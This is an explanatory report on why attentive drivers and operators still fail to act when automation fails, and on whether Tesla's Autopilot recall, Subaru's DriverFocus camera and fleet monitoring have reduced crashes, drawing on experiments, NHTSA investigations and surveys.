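P(avoid) = P(look) × P(avoid, given look)

Suppose that 72% of the drivers who are looking avoid the obstacle, as in the Volvo experiments, and that nobody else does.

| Drivers who are looking | Of those, drivers who avoid the crash | All drivers who avoid the crash |
|---|---|---|
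| 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 100% | 72% | 72% |
| 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

In this example, raising the share of drivers who look from 60% to 100% would prevent 29 more crashes per 100 drivers, whereas improving the response alone would prevent 11. The remaining 28 crashes would happen even with everyone looking, so preventing any of them would take a better response rather than better reminders.

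The calculation assumes that people who look because of a reminder respond as well as people who would have looked anyway. They may respond less well because they may still be thinking about whatever the reminder interrupted. If only half of the additional 40 drivers avoided the obstacle, the total would rise from 43% to 63% instead of 72%.

### Looking as early but acting later

The Volvo experiments had no group that drove manually. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual and partially automated driving in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Forty-eight people drove through a town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with partial automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. Half the drives were in daylight and half after dark. The drivers knew that the automation could not detect or respond to any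 hazard.

Each drive had six events. In three, a hazard developed: a pedestrian crossed from the left or the right, or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. In the other three, the pedestrian stopped at the edge of the road or the car waited. When a hazard developed, drivers first fixated it about as early with automation as without, but they braked or steered later with automation.

| First braking or steering, relative to when the hazard developed | Driving by hand | With automation | Delay |
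|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

When driving by hand, people often slowed down while the pedestrian from the left was still approaching. With automation, they tended to wait until the pedestrian had stepped into the road. At 30 mph, the car travels another 44 feet for each second of delay. People using automation were also less likely to react at all to the pedestrians who stopped at the edge of the road.

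Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers either expected the automation to respond, despite what they knew about it, or needed extra time because their hands were off the wheel. Part of the delay may also have come from the instructions rather than from misplaced trust. Drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering turned it off, so they had reason to wait and see whether a pedestrian would cross.

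Lee and colleagues' results show that drivers who look at a hazard just as early as others can still act later. The events came about once a minute, though, which probably kept drivers more alert than on an ordinary drive. The time of the first fixation also does not show how long or how carefully drivers watched a hazard afterward. Lee and colleagues did not test reminders, training or any other intervention, so their results cannot show whether one would remove the delay.

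### Reading the evidence without taking it in

Control-room tasks are useful here because operators have more time than drivers and don't have to take over steering. In the first of two AutoCAMS experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The computer also recorded how long students spent on each reading, which gives some idea of whether they took it in.

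Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. They had apparently noticed that something didn't fit and were trying to work out why. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no more time than usual, even on readings that contradicted it.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, five checked everything but still followed the wrong diagnosis, and four of those five could not report the evidence correctly. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

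Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students kept checking but had stopped paying attention to what they found.

The three students who wrongly remembered a normal nitrogen flow reported what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. They may not have seen the real value, or they may have glanced at it and remembered what they expected. Manzey and colleagues consider biased interpretation unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, but it is hard to be sure with only four people. A strong expectation may also be one reason people stop paying attention to a reading.

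### Not seeing, not expecting to act, or acting too slowly

Inattentional blindness, misplaced expectation and a slow return to control leave different traces, but they can all look the same to an observer because in each case someone is looking at the problem and doesn't solve it in time.

| Explanation | What it should look like | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | No surprise, no longer look, and poor recall afterward | AutoCAMS students who could not report readings they had opened |
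| Misplaced expectation | Surprise at the normal time, but a late response or none | High-trust Volvo drivers who steered later than low-trust drivers |
| Slow return to control | A decision to act, followed by a late or clumsy response | Delft students who tried to avoid an obstacle but could not get control back from the automation |

Some of the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track may have experienced more than one of these. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car ahead swerved, although their eyes were pointed at it when it first came into view. That suggests inattentional blindness at the first opportunity, although the obstacle was far away and they may have seen it briefly and forgotten. At the second opportunity, it was directly in front of them, and expectation better explains why so many did nothing.

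Victor and colleagues favor expectation as the overall explanation, arguing that drivers were paying attention but predicted wrongly. The timing of surprise supports this when high-trust drivers are compared with low-trust drivers. The evidence is less clear within the high-trust group, where drivers who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who didn't. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is still possible that some of the drivers who crashed were slow to notice the problem.

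A slow return to control explains less of the Volvo result, because drivers who were already holding the wheel did no better. It could matter more when the response takes skill. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, one version of the aid carried out repairs and controlled the faulty system itself. Students who used this version did not get better at controlling the system by hand, while students with less automated aids did. The first group kept their ability to diagnose faults, so operators like them might recognize a failure immediately but still handle it badly.

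The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A flash or vibration can help someone who hasn't noticed a problem, if the equipment can detect the problem. Such an alert may do little for someone who has seen the bag and is waiting for the car to steer, unless it also makes clear that the car won't. Practice at taking over would help people who respond slowly or clumsily, but only once they have decided to act.

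### Looking is still necessary

Despite these results, there is a fair case for reminding people to look. On the Volvo track, most of the drivers who were watching the road avoided the obstacle, and the driver who was asleep in the first experiment was saved only because the car braked. Unless a sound or vibration reveals a failure, a person has to see it before expectations or skill can make any difference.

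The drivers who crashed had also looked at the road less than the others. In the third experiment, 38% of them looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Almost everyone watched the road throughout the last two seconds, so these drivers were looking at the obstacle when they crashed. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, however, Tivesten and colleagues later found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half hour before.

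These drivers may have understood the situation less well because they looked less. Or high trust may have made them both look away and respond late, in which case forcing them to look ahead would not fix the underlying problem. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign drivers to look more or less.

Tivesten and colleagues also found that responding slowly to reminders and staring at the center of the road were warning signs. How quickly a driver responds to a reminder may therefore be a better indicator of readiness to act than time spent looking ahead, although none of these experiments tested a system that used response speed.

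### How far do staged events generalize?

Conditions on the Volvo track may have made people more passive than they would be on a highway, where a real stopped car gives a driver much more reason to brake. Every participant worked for the company that made the car, and two experimenters rode along, one of them as a backup driver. The balloon car did not look real. Some who crashed in the second experiment said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the bag probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two said they had decided not to intervene.

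Other conditions probably made people more careful. They knew they were in a study, many had just taken a class on the car's limitations, and they had used the automation for only half an hour. An owner may have built up trust over months of trouble-free driving and may never have read the manual. Russell and colleagues also gave each driver only about four hours with the car, and they expect the effect of their training to fade as drivers gain experience.

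We therefore can't use 28% as an estimate of how often attentive drivers fail to respond on real roads. The rate could be lower there because the danger is real, or higher because drivers have had longer to come to trust the system. The experiments are much better evidence that such failures happen, since they occurred with two kinds of obstacle, with hands on and off the wheel, and after explicit training.

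It is also unclear how much of the 28% is due to automation. The car ahead hid the obstacle until about three seconds before impact, and some people driving by hand might have hit it too. To find out, researchers would need a group that drove manually behind the same car at the same distance.

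## Have these measures reduced crashes in everyday driving?

It is still unclear whether attention reminders and driver monitoring have reduced crashes in everyday driving. One of the largest tests began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update meant to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards against inattention. Crashes continued afterward, but it is impossible to tell from their number alone how many would have happened without the update.

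### The crashes behind the recall

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes the investigation that led to the recall. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, it lost traction on a wet or slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering, and the car left the road.

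Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of those cases, including 19 with at least ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake until the last second, if at all.

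NHTSA notes that these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention. It concludes that they were not engaged enough in driving and that the warnings did not keep their attention on the road. That conclusion is reasonable, but records of braking and steering don't show where a driver was looking. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road and still responded too late, as happened on the Volvo test track.

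### What Tesla changed

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that automated steering is off | Optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls |
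| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they turn it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Attention messages are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the center screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The suspension is probably the most important change for drivers who repeatedly ignore reminders. In the month-long Autopilot study, lockouts lasted only until the end of the trip, and one driver had 12. That driver would probably have lost Autopilot for a week under the new rule. The larger message is less promising, because drivers still have to look away from the road to read it, as they did in that study.

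The first change did not apply automatically to cars already on the road. Their owners had to find the setting in a menu, and they could switch it on or off even while driving. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation.

NHTSA tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference from older software in when the warnings began. This suggests that drivers can avoid at least part of the improvement by covering the camera. The test doesn't show how well the update works when the camera can see the driver.

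### Twenty crashes in updated cars

By late April 2024, about four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode the steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites these crashes and the preliminary tests among the reasons for opening a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

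Between August 2022 and the end of August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty crashes in four and a half months is between four and five a month, a fall of about three-quarters. Someone could easily use this drop to argue that the update was a success.

That comparison makes the update look much better than it should. The count was preliminary and included only cars that had the update when they crashed, and not all cars would have had it at first. Some reports may also have arrived later. A federal order requires carmakers to report crashes involving such systems within one to five days, depending on severity, but CBT News reports that NHTSA found Tesla had filed many reports months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

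The mix of crashes also didn't change in a way that would show drivers were watching the road more. Frontal crashes made up 45% of crashes before the recall and 45% of the 20 crashes after it, though 20 crashes are too few to rule out a real change.

To compare crash risk, researchers need to know how far people drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions drivers had received. With these figures, researchers could compare crashes per million miles and check whether the new penalties were being used.

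Even then, cars that got the update early might have differed from those that got it late, and the comparison gets harder as fewer cars are left without it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, but not whether the update worked. If Tesla had updated randomly chosen cars a few months before the rest, comparing the two groups' crash rates during those months would have been much more informative.

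RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, two years after it began. A Reuters story from September 2026, republished by Claims Journal as *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), mentions the recall and two newer Tesla investigations but does not report a result from this inquiry.

### Sleeping drivers and doll heads

According to the same story, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, cited 43 videos in a letter to the US transportation secretary. The videos, identified by NBC News, appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, and 17 of them were from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers using sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

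If the videos are genuine, some drivers can still stop supervising the car for long enough to fall asleep. The videos don't show whether this has become more or less common since the recall, because their number also depends on how many Teslas are on the road and how often other people film them. People are also unlikely to post videos of drivers who woke up because of a reminder.

In August 2026, Tesla announced a similar recall in China, covering 2.74 million Model 3 and Model Y cars. *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that China's market regulator had concluded that force on the steering wheel can't reliably show whether a driver is watching the road. The update will add cabin-camera monitoring. Drivers can fool a camera too, and some in China had reportedly put plastic doll heads near the rear-view mirror so that the system would detect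 a face looking forward.

This recall could provide better evidence than a comparison between brands, because researchers can compare the same cars before and after the update adds gaze monitoring. They should count crashes in all driving, not just when the automation is on. Some owners may dislike the camera and use the automation less, which would reduce crashes with the automation on even if each mile driven with it remained just as dangerous.

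### Most Subaru owners leave the monitor on

A monitoring system can't prevent crashes if drivers switch it off. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 US owners of Subarus with a driver-facing camera. When DriverFocus detects distraction, it beeps three times and displays a message to watch the road. It also warns drowsy drivers.

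| Answer | Share | Who was asked |
|---|---|---|
| Drive with it on most times or every time | 87% | All owners |
| Never drive with it on | 5% | All owners |
| Turned it off in their driver profile | 4% | Owners with a profile |
| Agree that it encourages them to drive more safely | 64% | Owners who use it at least rarely |
| Agree that they look away from the road less | 43% | Owners who use it at least rarely |
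| Believe an alert helped them avoid a crash | 19% | Owners who use it at least rarely |

Most of these drivers find the system acceptable, even though 97% of those who used it had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days. But the high rate of use is partly due to the default setting. DriverFocus usually comes back on whenever the car starts, as the system required in the European Union must, unless the car recognizes a driver who has turned it off in a saved profile.

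Users' acceptance of the alerts does not show that the alerts work. Fewer than half of the users thought they looked away from the road less, and the survey had no eye tracking to check whether they were right. Another 19% figure, the share who believed an alert had prevented a crash, is not good evidence of prevented crashes, because a driver who hears a beep, looks up and sees brake lights will naturally credit the beep but might have looked up in time without it.

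The survey probably overstates how popular the system would be among drivers in general. Only 1.7% of the 200,000 people invited completed it, and 69% of those who did were over 60. Older people tend to drive distracted less often, so they may receive fewer alerts and find them less annoying. IIHS paid for the study and designed the survey with Subaru, which sent out the invitations.

Among the 133 people who explained why they had turned the system off in their profile, the most common reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%). Cox and colleagues suggest that people who receive many alerts may have the most to gain from the system. That is true if they look away a lot, but less so if the camera keeps misreading their faces, and 9% of this group said it did not work well with their glasses.

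Drivers and researchers may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Of the drivers who had received an alert, 43% said they were undistracted most times or every time. But when asked what they had been doing on such occasions, 37% mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, so many of these alerts were probably correct.

### Comparing cars with and without a camera

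Insurance claims could provide the missing evidence, because insurers record far more crashes than any experiment does. But simply comparing cars with and without a camera would be misleading. Carmakers mostly use these cameras together with partial automation, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). Such cars also tend to be newer and more expensive, with better automatic braking and different buyers. Any of these differences could explain fewer claims, even if the camera had no effect.

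Comparing different brands of partial automation has the same problem. NHTSA found that Autopilot had weaker safeguards against inattention than its competitors, but it also responded differently when drivers tried to adjust the steering. It resisted them, then switched off automated steering if they succeeded, while other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. A difference in crash rates could come from the safeguards, the steering design, or drivers expecting too much because of the name "Autopilot".

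Tesla's record could also look worse than its competitors' because its cars report some crashes automatically, while most other carmakers rely mainly on customers to report them. But Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Tesla's published crash rates usually count only crashes that set off one of these devices, so they leave out many less severe ones. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of individual crashes as well as the number of reports.

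DriverFocus is a better subject for a claims study because it works with or without partial automation. Subaru made it standard on some versions of its models and optional on others, so researchers could compare cars of the same model and year with and without it. They would still have to account for other differences between versions, and for people who choose the camera because they worry about distraction.

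The study would also have to be large. Suppose four in every 100 cars without the camera crash each year and the camera prevents 10% of those crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 37,000 cars with the camera and 37,000 without it for a year. Detecting a 5% reduction would take about four times as many cars. The smaller effect may be more realistic, because insurance claims include many crashes unrelated to distraction.

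### Alerts and coaching in truck and bus fleets

A trucking or bus company can do more than a carmaker when a camera detects a tired or distracted driver. Besides sounding an alert in the cab, the system can notify the company, and a supervisor can phone the driver or review the recording with them later. If a company introduces all of this at once, researchers can't tell from a fall in crashes whether the alert helped or drivers became more careful because their employer was watching.

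A good trial would record one group of drivers without alerting anyone, alert only the driver in a second group, and alert both driver and employer in a third. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the driver alert, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of alerting the employer. The first comparison is more relevant to private cars. Few private drivers have anyone who can call them or threaten their job, so a large effect from employer coaching would not carry over to them.

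The choice of outcome matters just as much. A small fleet can measure fatigue events, such as the driver's eyes staying closed for too long, and distraction events, such as a long look away from the road, because both are much more common than crashes. But if the same camera triggers the alerts and counts the events, drivers can lower the count by blocking the lens or turning away from it. Fewer fatigue events also don't necessarily mean fewer crashes, since a driver may keep their eyes open and still react slowly.

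Counting crashes avoids this problem but requires many more vehicles. A fleet of 500 trucks with ten crashes per 100 trucks a year would have about 50 crashes a year, and chance alone could easily change that number by seven or more from one year to the next. A real 10% reduction would prevent only about five crashes, so it would be hard to detect. A company that sells the cameras has an interest in reporting whichever outcome improved, so it matters who paid for a trial and whether the researchers chose the outcome in advance.

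### Why crash records rarely contain gaze

Police usually arrive after a crash and have to rely on what drivers and witnesses tell them. A driver may not admit to looking at a phone, or may not remember where they were looking. The official US count of deaths in crashes involving distraction was 3,275 in 2023, but Cox and colleagues cite research that puts the true number at about three times that. They also cite an estimate that deaths in crashes involving drowsiness were nine times the official count of 633.

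This undercounting would not necessarily hide a camera's benefit if police missed the same share of distraction crashes in every car. But they may miss fewer in cars with cameras, because those cars can keep evidence of distraction. Monitored cars could then appear to have more distraction crashes only because investigators recognized more of them. It is safer to compare all crashes, or types in which distraction and drowsiness are especially common, such as rear-end collisions and single cars leaving the road.

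Even cars with cameras save little gaze data. BlueCruise kept only the last five seconds, and European rules require cars to delete the data from their distraction warnings immediately. Researchers would need at least the last 30 seconds, along with whether the monitor was on, which alerts it gave and how the driver responded. They would also need records of where drivers look when nothing goes wrong. Even if 40% of drivers who crashed had just looked away for more than two seconds, that would mean little unless researchers knew how often other drivers do the same without crashing.
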